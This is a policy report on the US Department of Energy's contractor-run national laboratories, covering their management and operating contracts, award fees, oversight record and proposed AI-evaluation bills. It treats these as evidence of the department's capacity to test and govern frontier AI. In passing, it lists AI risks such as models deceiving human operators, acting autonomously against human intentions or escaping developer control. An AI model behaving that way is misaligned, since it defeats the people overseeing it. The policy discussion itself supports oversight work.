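# Contractor-operated national laboratories and the US Department of Energy's management record as evidence of its capacity to govern AI

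## The department, its laboratories and the AI tasks proposed for them

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for nuclear weapons, the cleanup of the sites where the country made them, energy policy, and much of the government's research in the physical sciences. Weapons and cleanup take more than half of its budget. Congress created the department in 1977, and it inherited plants and laboratories that go back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. It owns 17 national laboratories. Universities, nonprofit organizations and private firms run 16 of them under contract, and federal employees run one.

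Since 2023, laboratory scientists and members of Congress have proposed that this system do some of the government's work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The department also has a long, well-documented history of trouble with its contractors. Much of the documentation comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies' spending and programs for Congress. GAO publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot order agencies to make them. It has kept DOE's contract management on its list of high-risk federal activities since 1990.

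One objection is that a department struggling to finish a building on budget may be a poor choice to evaluate or protect an AI model, though the two jobs may have little in common.

### Offices and laboratories

Three parts of DOE are most relevant to this report. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organized agency within the department, maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. The Office of Environmental Management cleans up sites contaminated by weapons production and nuclear research. The Office of Science oversees ten laboratories devoted mainly to open research. Smaller offices deal with nuclear power, fossil fuels and other energy technologies. DOE has reorganized and renamed several of these offices since 2025, so the names in older bills and audits do not always match the current ones.

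| Overseeing office | Laboratories |
|---|---|
| Office of Science | Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermi, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC, Thomas Jefferson |
| NNSA | Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia |
| Office of Environmental Management | Savannah River |
| Office of Nuclear Energy | Idaho |
| Other energy offices | National Energy Technology Laboratory; National Laboratory of the Rockies (the National Renewable Energy Laboratory until December 2025) |

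Federal staff run only the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which works largely on fossil fuels. The other 16 laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, which are privately operated and each have a long-term tie to one federal sponsor. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* page, the federal government has 39 such centers, so DOE sponsors about two in five of them. It sponsors them almost entirely through management and operating contracts, long-term agreements under which an outside organization employs the staff and runs the site.

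The case for giving the department a role in AI depends on a few of its laboratories. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have the nuclear weapons expertise, and Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore have the largest supercomputers. Fermi, which runs particle accelerators, has not been proposed as a place to evaluate frontier models.

### Why the laboratories come up in AI policy

Nuclear secrecy is the most distinctive reason to involve DOE in evaluating AI. To test whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to tell correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and the correct answers are secret. An AI company cannot hire a few physicists and write the test itself. NNSA and its laboratories hold the answers, and in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), its sponsors called the agency's datasets on nuclear deterrence and strategic weapons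 the foremost in the world. The argument is strong for nuclear weapons but much weaker for other fields. The laboratories also employ biologists and computer security specialists, but DOE has no comparable monopoly on what they know.

DOE also buys supercomputers for its laboratories. It spent $1.8 billion on its Exascale Computing Project to prepare for machines that can perform a billion billion calculations a second, and it planned three of them, at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) announced two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them around Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform.

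The last reason is the laboratories' staff. The Senate sponsors counted more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at the 17 laboratories. DOE grants its own security clearances, including the "Q" clearance that gives access to nuclear weapons information, and many laboratory employees hold one. A new testing agency would need years to assemble a cleared technical staff of any size. However, the 40,000 figure covers every discipline at every laboratory, and it doesn't show how many of these people have clearances or know much about large AI models.

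### What Congress has considered

The laboratories made their own case first, in a 200-page report on AI for science, energy and security that their staff published in the summer of 2023 and drew on to brief Congress. Taylor (2023), in *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*, described the plan as a potential multibillion-dollar successor to the exascale project. It consisted entirely of research, including AI models for scientific problems, fast approximations of slow simulations, robots that run experiments, and AI-generated starting points for new nuclear weapon designs. Rick Stevens, who led computing at Argonne and helped organize the report, argued that only DOE and NNSA could do this work properly. He also said that the department was "probably not the right organization to be the lead on monitoring and regulation." This concession carries more weight than his argument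 for the plan because he was asking for a much larger role and more money at the time.

Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who chaired the committee that oversees DOE, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska introduced the Department of Energy AI Act on July 10, 2024. It would have written into law the department's plan for a centralized AI program, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST). The program's four parts were assembling training data, building computing platforms, developing safe and trustworthy models, and adapting those models to DOE's missions. Laboratories would have competed to host at least eight AI research centers. The version the committee later approved would also have required DOE to hire and train at least 500 researchers.

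A smaller part of the 2024 bill concerned risk. DOE would have run a program to evaluate and reduce the dangers of AI systems, in consultation with federal defense, intelligence, homeland security and commerce agencies. The dangers ranged from help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to malware, deception of human operators, and autonomous action against human intentions. The program would have put no duties on AI companies, so DOE could have studied a private model only with its developer's cooperation.

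The *Department of Energy AI Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, puts the bill's funding at $2.4 billion a year for five years. That sum appears to come from the July text, which also promised each center at least $30 million a year. The program section that the committee approved on November 21, 2024 has neither figure. The full Senate never passed the bill, which expired with that Congress in January 2025, leaving FASST without a statute. DOE now presents its AI work as the Genesis Mission, which its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, updated 2026) describes as joining the laboratories' computing, data and AI into a single system.

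On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a much tougher proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. The program would cover any system whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the Secretary could change that threshold only with Congress's approval. Developers of covered systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the system. A developer that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

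The program would offer classified testing in which testers as skilled as sophisticated real attackers try to break each model's safeguards. It would give developers a formal report on the results. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The program would also develop options, including "potential nationalization," in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

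The bill sets no passing grade. A developer must take part in the program before release, but a bad result would not by itself stop the release. The ban applies only when a developer gives outsiders access, so a company could go on using an untested model internally. The bill authorizes no money and does not mention the national laboratories. It places the program "within the Department of Energy" and leaves the Secretary to decide who does the work. Given where DOE's technical staff are, the laboratories would almost certainly do much of it, but that is an inference.

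The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and was still pending a year later. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, citing recent break-ins by AI agents and arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that his chamber would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump dismissed the urgency of federal rules. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

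### The turn toward Commerce

By then the main proposals in Congress had shifted from the Energy Department to the Commerce Department. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them. Each would create a new regulator in Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, a power the Hawley-Blumenthal bill lacks.

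The three proposals differ over who tests models and how much the government must approve. The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill, announced on July 23 by Representative Jay Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In November, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a revised version that relies on independent verification organizations for testing and sets no binding federal safety standards, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on outside verifiers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies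 use them, even internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's existing AI testing body, require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

The White House has also passed over DOE. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. It assigns classified testing of those abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, in consultation with Commerce's standards institute. DOE could be included only under a general phrase about coordinating with other agencies. The scheme is formally voluntary, and the order disclaims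 any mandatory licensing, but it may have become closer to mandatory in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that the approval requirement in the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

One proposal that seems well suited to the department's laboratories would give the work to other centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers check the government's standards for frontier models, since restrictions on outside work keep such centers from depending on AI companies for money. It names Defense Department centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because they already work with the agencies in charge. That choice makes sense for hacking, where those agencies have the expertise, but it would make less sense for nuclear weapons.

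None of this rules out DOE. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce all these bills. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that holds the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, has set out six principles of her own in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). A Commerce regulator could also pay DOE laboratories to do its nuclear testing, as other agencies already pay them for research.

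### Five separate tasks

These proposals require very different kinds of work. AI governance capacity, the ability to do the government's part in managing frontier AI, covers five tasks, and an organization can be good at one but bad at another.

Testing an AI model means giving it questions and simulated jobs, and trying to break its safeguards, to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Laboratory scientists could do this technical work, and both the 2024 and the 2025 Senate bills would have given DOE some of it.

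Testing AI models can require the government to protect their weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A thief with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recover the copy. If the Secretary of Energy used the power in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to request weights from every covered developer, DOE would hold several companies' most valuable secrets at once. Having evaluators work inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, would spare the government much of this security work.

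Building or hosting computing covers the machines and the halls, power supply and cooling they need, whether the government uses them to train its own models or to run tests for others. The 2024 bill gave this task a large role, but the 2025 bill barely addresses it.

Setting and enforcing rules means deciding what developers must do and penalizing or stopping those who do not comply. A contractor cannot make these decisions because federal rules treat them as inherently governmental functions, which only public officials may exercise. A laboratory could supply the test results, but federal employees in Washington would have to act on them.

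Incident response begins after something has gone wrong, such as a model escaping its developer's control or someone stealing its weights. Officials then have hours or days to work out what happened and contain it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines an "adverse AI incident" broadly to include deception by a model and serious harm to labor markets. But the bill's program would only estimate how likely such incidents are and recommend plans for them, and nobody is assigned to carry the plans out. DOE's closest experience is probably the work of NNSA's Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which responds to radiological accidents and threats.

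DOE earned its reputation for poor management mostly in other work, on nuclear construction projects and cleanups of contaminated sites that take contractors decades. How relevant is that record to each of the five tasks?

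## How a management and operating contract works

Contractors do most of the work for which people praise or blame DOE. The department uses management and operating contracts to carry out 90 percent of its mission, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026). An AI testing program at a national laboratory would almost certainly run under one of these contracts, and the contract's terms would determine who employs the testers and who pays when something goes wrong.

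### Wartime origins

The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Engineer District, the army organization in charge, needed physicists and chemists immediately, and many of the best worked at universities. It had the University of California manage a new laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The University of Chicago ran the laboratory that later became Argonne, and the chemical company DuPont ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. The government paid for the work, but the scientists worked for a university or a company, so the usual federal restrictions on hiring and pay did not apply to them.

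Congress kept the system after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and allowed it to hire contractors to manage government-owned plants. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* page traces the present contracts to that law. The commission also had the authority to turn the laboratories into ordinary federal ones. *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000) says it chose not to because most of the scientists did not want to join the military or the civil service. They expected more freedom and better salaries from universities and industry.

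The contractors were not always willing. The University of Chicago thought managing nuclear production plants in peacetime did not fit its educational mission, and the Monsanto Chemical Company took over the university's laboratory at Oak Ridge. The commission had to persuade the telephone company AT&T to run Sandia.

The recruiting argument also applies to AI, though less strongly. A laboratory can usually pay a machine learning researcher more than a federal agency can, but an AI company can pay far more than either.

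### Three terms that overlap

"Government-owned, contractor-operated" describes a physical arrangement. The government owns the site and equipment, and a private organization employs the staff and runs the place.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, has long defined a management and operating contract as an agreement to operate, maintain or support a government-owned or government-controlled establishment that works mainly on the contracting agency's major programs. DOE is the only federal agency with authority to use such contracts.

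A federally funded research and development center is a research organization given special status to meet a long-term research need that neither federal employees nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counted 41 in February 2026, two more than the number on DOE's page.

A site can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others:

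| Example | Government-owned, contractor-operated | Management and operating contract | Federally funded research and development center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pantex Plant, Texas | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hanford cleanup, Washington | Yes | No | No |
| Project Air Force, run by RAND | No | No | Yes |
| National Energy Technology Laboratory | No | No | No |

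A management and operating contract can cover a factory as well as a research center. NNSA (2024) awarded one to PanTeXas Deterrence for Pantex, which assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. At cleanup sites such as Hanford, the Office of Environmental Management orders work in separate packages called task orders, and GAO has urged DOE to improve their cost performance. Some sites have both kinds of contractor. At Los Alamos, Triad National Security runs the laboratory and N3B cleans up old waste under a separate contract. In fiscal 2025, N3B earned $4.1 million of the $5.0 million in fee that depended on subjective ratings, according to the Department of Energy.

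For AI testing, a laboratory's research-center status may matter more than its contract. Under the rules, such a center gets unusual access to sensitive government and company data, and in return it must act objectively, avoid organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its activities to its sponsor. AI developers would have some reason to trust a laboratory bound by these rules, provided it did not also do business with their competitors.

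However, the same rules bar a center from using its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts, and allow it to work for another agency only if the private sector lacks the capability. Testing an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapon design is easy to justify under these rules, since no private firm has the secret answers. Routine tests of hacking skill or deception are harder to justify, because private evaluators already do them.

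### Who does the work and who pays for it

The US government owns Los Alamos. Triad, a partnership of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the nonprofit research organization Battelle, employs the laboratory's staff and manages its daily operations. The contract has no fixed list of products. Instead, NNSA specifies the contractor's activities in documents called work authorizations, as GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2021) explains. Triad then plans the work, buys what it needs and hires subcontractors. The government remains responsible for determining that overall prices are fair and reasonable, as GAO has noted about NNSA's construction work.

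This flexibility would let NNSA add AI model testing to a laboratory's work without holding a new competition, which could save a year or more. Triad's contract also has a standard clause for work that DOE does not fund, so a regulator in the Commerce Department could pay for tests.

DOE reimburses the operator's costs if they are allowable, which broadly means reasonable and incurred for work under the contract. If a building costs twice its estimate, the government normally pays the difference. But clauses in Triad's contract let officials refuse improper costs and penalize the contractor for claiming them (Department of Energy, 2024).

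The government also carries most of the legal risk, and no university could afford to run a plutonium facility if it didn't. Under DOE's standard terms, the government generally covers a laboratory operator's liabilities to outsiders, except those caused by senior managers' willful misconduct or bad faith. In an early change to Triad's contract, DOE defined the "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks for which the government would indemnify the company.

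If a laboratory held AI companies' model weights and a thief copied them, the loss could run to billions of dollars, and a clause designed for nuclear accidents might not cover it. DOE and the developers would have to settle coverage before the laboratory received any weights.

### How operators earn their fees

The operator receives a fee on top of its costs. A fixed fee, which some contracts call a base fee, does not depend on performance. DOE calls a performance fee an award fee when officials judge the work partly by subjective criteria. Some contracts also reward good performance with extra years on the contract, called award terms.

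According to the Department of Energy, these fees average less than 3.5 percent of annual operating costs across its research centers and less than 1 percent at the ten Office of Science laboratories.

Contracts differ in how much of the fee is guaranteed. Honeywell, which runs NNSA's Kansas City plant, earned $62.7 million in fiscal 2022, about a third of it ($21.4 million) in fixed fees, according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Publishes Fiscal 2022 Site Management Report Cards*. When the Department of Energy sought bids to run the Thomas Jefferson laboratory from June 2026, it set the base fee at zero and made the whole fee depend on performance.

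Award terms can keep an operator in place for a long time. UChicago Argonne won the Argonne contract in 2006 for five years and could earn up to 15 more. Those 20 years ended in September 2026, and the same operator began a new five-year contract the next day (Bennet 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*). NNSA, by contrast, used one-year extensions, which its administrator, Jill Hruby, called "incredibly destabilizing" because the sites couldn't keep their leaders (Defense Daily, *DoE Nuclear Weapons Agency Moving Away From One-Year Options*).

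NNSA sets the award fee through an annual evaluation. The plan that NNSA (2024) agreed with Triad for fiscal 2025 divided the work into six goals and assigned each a share of the fee. Officials gave feedback twice during the year and drew on audits, inspections and the contractor's self-assessment. They rated each goal Excellent (worth 91 to 100 percent of the fee), Very Good (76 to 90 percent), Good, Satisfactory or Unsatisfactory. Triad could ask for a meeting to make its case, but a federal fee official made the final decision alone.

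### The Los Alamos contract in numbers

Triad won the contract in June 2018. The contract could run until October 2028, according to Govly's *Definitive Contract #89233218CNA000001*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) gave Triad an overall rating of Very Good and 89 percent of its award fee for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The last column below shows the fee at stake for each goal multiplied by the percentage that Triad earned.

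| Goal | Fee at stake ($ million) | Rating | Share earned | Fee earned ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 9.96 | Very Good | 90% | 8.96 |
| Global nuclear security | 2.85 | Excellent | 93% | 2.65 |
| Science and technology | 2.85 | Excellent | 98% | 2.79 |
| Safety, security and business operations | 4.27 | Very Good | 85% | 3.63 |
| Construction and infrastructure | 4.27 | Good | 75% | 3.20 |
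| Leadership | 4.27 | Excellent | 93% | 3.97 |
| **Total** | **28.46** | **Very Good** | **89%** | **25.20** |

Los Alamos National Laboratory had an annual budget of $5.28 billion, according to its *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026). The available award fee was 0.54 percent of the budget, and the fee earned was 0.48 percent. Triad missed out on about $3.3 million, or roughly six cents for every $100 in the budget. Any fixed fee would add to Triad's income but would not change what a bad year costs the company.

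The fee is a weak incentive to control costs. NNSA found that many high-priority construction projects at Los Alamos had run late and over budget, and it criticized Triad for "a lack of urgency." Triad lost a quarter of its construction fee, which came to $1.07 million. One badly managed building can cost taxpayers many times that. The evaluation also covered much other work, and strong results in science and leadership offset much of the loss.

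The ratings hardly differ between contractors, either. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*, the seven operators with a published percentage all earned between 89 and 92 percent of their award fees. For Triad, the difference between 89 and 92 percent would have been about $850,000. Perhaps all seven did similarly good work, but ratings this close together give managers little reason to change anything.

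Still, fthe effect of fees can be larger than this. In fiscal 2025, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, which runs the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, earned only about $13 million of a possible $32 million for incentives tied to clearly defined milestones. NNSA also cut the fee of Triad's predecessor after a badly packed waste canister from Los Alamos burst in 2014. GAO's *Department of Energy's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration* cites that case as an improvement in oversight. Even a small fee may matter to an operator with little of its own money invested.

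Fees also vary between laboratories for reasons that have little to do with size. Livermore's operator earned about $46.6 million in fiscal 2025, according to *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, by the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs. That is almost twice Triad's award fee, although Livermore spent about half as much federal money on research as Los Alamos, which Triad runs. The totals were $2.1 billion and $4.0 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*.

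Some of NNSA's own staff think the award fee does harm. In *Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, a six-member team reviewed how the agency works with its contractors (Barela, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The team warned that annual payments for completing a list of milestones can set companies' profits against national security, as ExchangeMonitor reported. It proposed five-year contracts with five-year extensions for good performance. In a presentation on the reforms, Tilden (2023) listed a plan to end award fees as the first recommendation. But NNSA was still using them in 2025, when it adjusted the award fee available at its Nevada site to match the 2026 budget (NNSA, 2025).

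These critics and those who find the fee too small can both be right. A company may ignore the fee when deciding how carefully to manage a building, but its managers may still spend weeks documenting milestones to earn it.

Model testing would probably have only a small effect on an operator's fee. If NNSA had put testing under Triad's science goal, testing would have shared $2.85 million with six other objectives. A separate contract line item, which identifies one piece of work within the larger contract, could help. *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a September 2026 GAO report, cites NNSA officials and contractors who said that line items allow separate fee plans and evaluations for high-risk projects. Line items also require more administration. NNSA had used them for only five of its 21 construction projects with approved baselines.

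### Keeping or replacing an operator

An operator should worry more about losing the whole contract than about the annual fee. A center's contract can initially last up to five years, and its sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time after a review. DOE says it prefers open competition but decides case by case. It usually seeks competing bids when an operator has performed badly, DOE sees a chance of lower costs or better work, good alternatives exist, or a laboratory's mission changes.

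Some operators stay for decades. Battelle has run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964. From fiscal 1998 to 2009, Congress used spending laws to require DOE to open every laboratory contract to competition unless the secretary gave a detailed reason not to. In 2009, DOE said that most new contractors had performed no better than the old ones. It also estimated that a competition took about 18 months of staff time and that each bidder spent $3 million to $5 million.

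Gallo lists the operators as of February 2026. DOE was then competing the Thomas Jefferson contract, so that entry may have changed.

| Laboratory | Operator | Federally funded research, fiscal 2024 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | 4,584 |
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security | 3,918 |
| Lawrence Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security | 2,189 |
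| Oak Ridge | UT-Battelle | 2,091 |
| Idaho | Battelle Energy Alliance | 1,594 |
| Pacific Northwest | Battelle Memorial Institute | 1,586 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | University of California | 1,140 |
| Argonne | UChicago Argonne | 1,076 |
| Rockies | Alliance for Energy Innovation | 848 |
| Brookhaven | Brookhaven Science Associates | 748 |
| SLAC | Stanford University | 527 |
| Fermi | Fermi Forward Discovery Group | 424 |
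| Savannah River | Battelle Savannah River Alliance | 250 |
| Thomas Jefferson | Jefferson Science Associates | 182 |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | Princeton University | 136 |
| Ames | Iowa State University | 39 |

NNSA's other main contracts cover its production and test sites. Consolidated Nuclear Security runs the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee, PanTeXas Deterrence runs Pantex, Honeywell runs Kansas City, and Mission Support and Test Services runs the Nevada site. NNSA used its last option to extend the Savannah River Site contract until September 30, 2027 (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027*). It is already seeking bids for the next contract.

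The same few organizations hold many of the contracts. Battelle, for example, runs or helps to run at least five of the 16 laboratories. Few organizations have the experience to manage nuclear weapons work, which makes it harder for the department to credibly threaten to replace an operator.

A change of operator can be limited, as it was at Los Alamos. DOE put the contract out to bid after concerns about the previous operator's performance, including health and safety problems. The University of California, a partner in the previous operator, returned as part of the new one, Triad. Most staff also usually stay when an operator changes. DOE counts this as an advantage because it can replace the managers without breaking up the laboratory. But problems in the workforce or the buildings also carry over to the new operator.

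Attempts to replace a contractor sometimes fail. In May 2022, NNSA canceled an award worth up to $28 billion over ten years for Fluor and Amentum to run Y-12 and Pantex together. Leone (2022) reported in *NNSA kills controversial award to manage main weapons production sites* that NNSA kept the existing operator for at least two more years. An agency has little leverage over a contractor it wants to replace if it can't complete a competition for the contract.

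### What a contractor may not decide

A contract cannot give an operator the government's authority. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long defined an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform it. These functions involve either discretion in applying government authority or value judgments in making decisions for the government. The regulation's examples include setting agency policy, deciding the content and application of regulations, and approving federal licenses. The definition normally excludes gathering information and giving officials advice or recommendations.

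The regulation has also barred operators under management and operating contracts from determining basic government policy, supervising federal employees or exercising regulatory powers in the government's name, though they may provide guards for their sites.

Technical work can be very influential without being an inherently governmental function. In 1960, Congress considered who should coordinate the engineering of the Air Force's long-range missiles, which a private company's laboratory was doing at the time. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, argued that the work was inherently governmental and that the Air Force should build its own technical staff. A House committee rejected the argument, and a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, took over the work. Dale and Moy regard the decision as the first time Congress endorsed research centers of this kind. If GAO had won,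 many of the centers might have become federal laboratories.

DOE's weapons program already separates technical judgment from official decisions. Each year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories, who work for contractors, assess whether the nuclear stockpile is safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume underground nuclear tests. They report to federal officials, but only the president can order a test.

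AI testing could work the same way. Laboratory staff could measure how much a model helps someone design a weapon, and could tell the Secretary of Energy that the model is too dangerous to release. But if a law required approval before release, as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would, a federal official would have to grant or refuse it. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, federal officials would have to decide whether to fine a developer that refused to hand over its weights.

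The hardest case is deciding what counts as a pass. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing one step of a weapon design from 5 percent to 8 percent. A physicist can measure the increase and explain how much that step matters, but whether the public should accept the increase is a value judgment. A laboratory could propose a limit, but a federal official would have to adopt it.

A contractor could still make the decision in practice if nobody in government understood the tests and officials therefore always accepted its recommendation. Federal rules partly address this problem by requiring an agency to have the expertise to review a research center's performance before setting it up. For frontier AI, DOE would need federal employees who could find a flaw in a laboratory's test and overrule its advice.

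## How the department oversees its contractors

In fiscal 2022, NNSA had about 1,800 federal employees to oversee about 59,000 contractor employees, according to GAO. With about one official for every 33 contractor employees, the agency can't watch the work directly, so it relies on rules, reports, samples and the contractors' own checks. For decades, laboratory managers have complained that this oversight is excessive, while auditors have complained that it is inadequate.

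### The layers

Headquarters program offices decide what the sites work on. Their managers write the requirements, set performance standards and track the results, often at several sites.

Staff in field offices, also called site offices, work at the laboratories and plants and oversee the operator day to day, mainly on contract management, safety and security. For example, an operator that wants to award a large subcontract may first need the consent of a federal contracting officer. The dollar threshold differs between sites, so a subcontract that needs review at one site may not need it at another. Operators draw money directly from federal accounts instead of billing DOE and waiting for payment. Officials are supposed to check once a year whether the costs were allowable, and if they object, they have to recover money that the operator has already spent.

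DOE's standing rules are called orders, and they bind an operator only through its contract. If DOE cancels an order, its requirements stay in force for the operator until officials change the contract, according to the Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026). Fermilab publishes the list in its contract, which has more than 50 orders, guides and standards in force. They cover accelerator safety, cybersecurity, aviation, official travel, and lifting heavy loads with cranes. None is specifically about AI, but one covers work for outside sponsors and would presumably apply if a Commerce Department regulator paid a laboratory to test AI models.

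Nearly every operator must also run a contractor assurance system to find problems, rank them by seriousness and fix them. Federal staff can then examine the system and its data instead of checking each activity themselves. This saves a lot of federal labor, but works only if the operator reports honestly on itself and officials can tell when it doesn't.

Other overseers work outside this chain of command. DOE's inspector general audits programs and investigates fraud, but can only recommend changes. The department's Office of Enterprise Assessments inspects safety and security and does not report to the program offices. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that Congress created in 1988, reviews safety at nuclear weapons and cleanup sites. It sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must respond but may reject them. The board's authority covers nuclear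 safety, so AI testing at Los Alamos would have no comparable outside technical reviewer unless Congress created one.

### Deciding what and deciding how

In principle, the government decides what a federally funded research center should achieve, and the operator decides how. NNSA might ask Livermore to find out by a certain date whether a new AI model helps a novice design a nuclear weapon. The laboratory would choose the questions, the testers and the statistical methods. If officials approved every question and every tester, they would be running the test themselves with the laboratory's staff.

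In practice, DOE often prescribes the method too. NNSA's guidance lists more than 30 kinds of contractor personnel actions that need federal approval or review, and the agency approves the contractors' annual pay increases. A laboratory that wanted to pay a machine learning researcher far outside its normal scale would probably have to ask for federal approval.

Some rules about how contractors do their work are worth having. DOE requires the design of all but the least hazardous nuclear facilities to be at least 90 percent complete before officials approve the project's budget and schedule. Cost estimates based on a half-finished design are unreliable, and an operator eager to start building may not want to wait.

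Securing model weights also calls for rules about how a laboratory protects them, because an unnoticed theft would not show in its results. Officials would have to inspect the access lists, logs and network connections, since by the time a theft showed up in the results, it would be too late to prevent it.

### Three reviews in three years

Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit it chartered to advise government, whether DOE gave its laboratories enough flexibility, oversaw them adequately and held them to account. For the academy's report, *Positioning DOE's Labs for the Future* (2013), a six-member panel and its staff consulted hundreds of officials inside and outside DOE and compared the department's practices with those at research centers that other agencies sponsor.

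The panel found that most laboratories were doing their work successfully and that the annual evaluations measured the right things. It supported DOE's move from checking individual transactions to examining contractors' assurance systems, on the principle of "trust but verify." But some of those systems were much more mature than others. Site office staff would also need new skills, because judging whether a system would catch a serious failure is different from checking that a form is complete.

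The panel also found that an operator's good results in other areas could hide a failed construction project in its rating. It recommended rating major projects separately. NNSA made construction a separate goal 12 years later, in its evaluation plans for fiscal 2025.

In late 2014, a congressional advisory panel on the governance of the nuclear weapons complex was much harsher. It was led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces. The panel visited sites, heard from experts and compared NNSA with other organizations that handle dangerous technology, including the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. It concluded that the 1999 reform, in which Congress made NNSA a separately organized agency inside DOE, had failed. It found that responsibility had become blurred between the department and the agency, and that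 relations between federal officials and the laboratories had deteriorated. The panel wanted to put the Secretary of Energy clearly in charge again instead of making NNSA more independent, but Congress kept the agency separately organized.

Congress gave a third group, the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories, a broader assignment covering all 17 laboratories. Its *Interim Report* (2015) presented preliminary findings in February, and a final report followed in October. For the first phase, the nine commissioners and their staff read earlier studies, visited five laboratories, held monthly public meetings, and interviewed people from the laboratories, DOE, other agencies and companies. Augustine was also a commissioner, so the second and third reviews were not entirely independent of each other.

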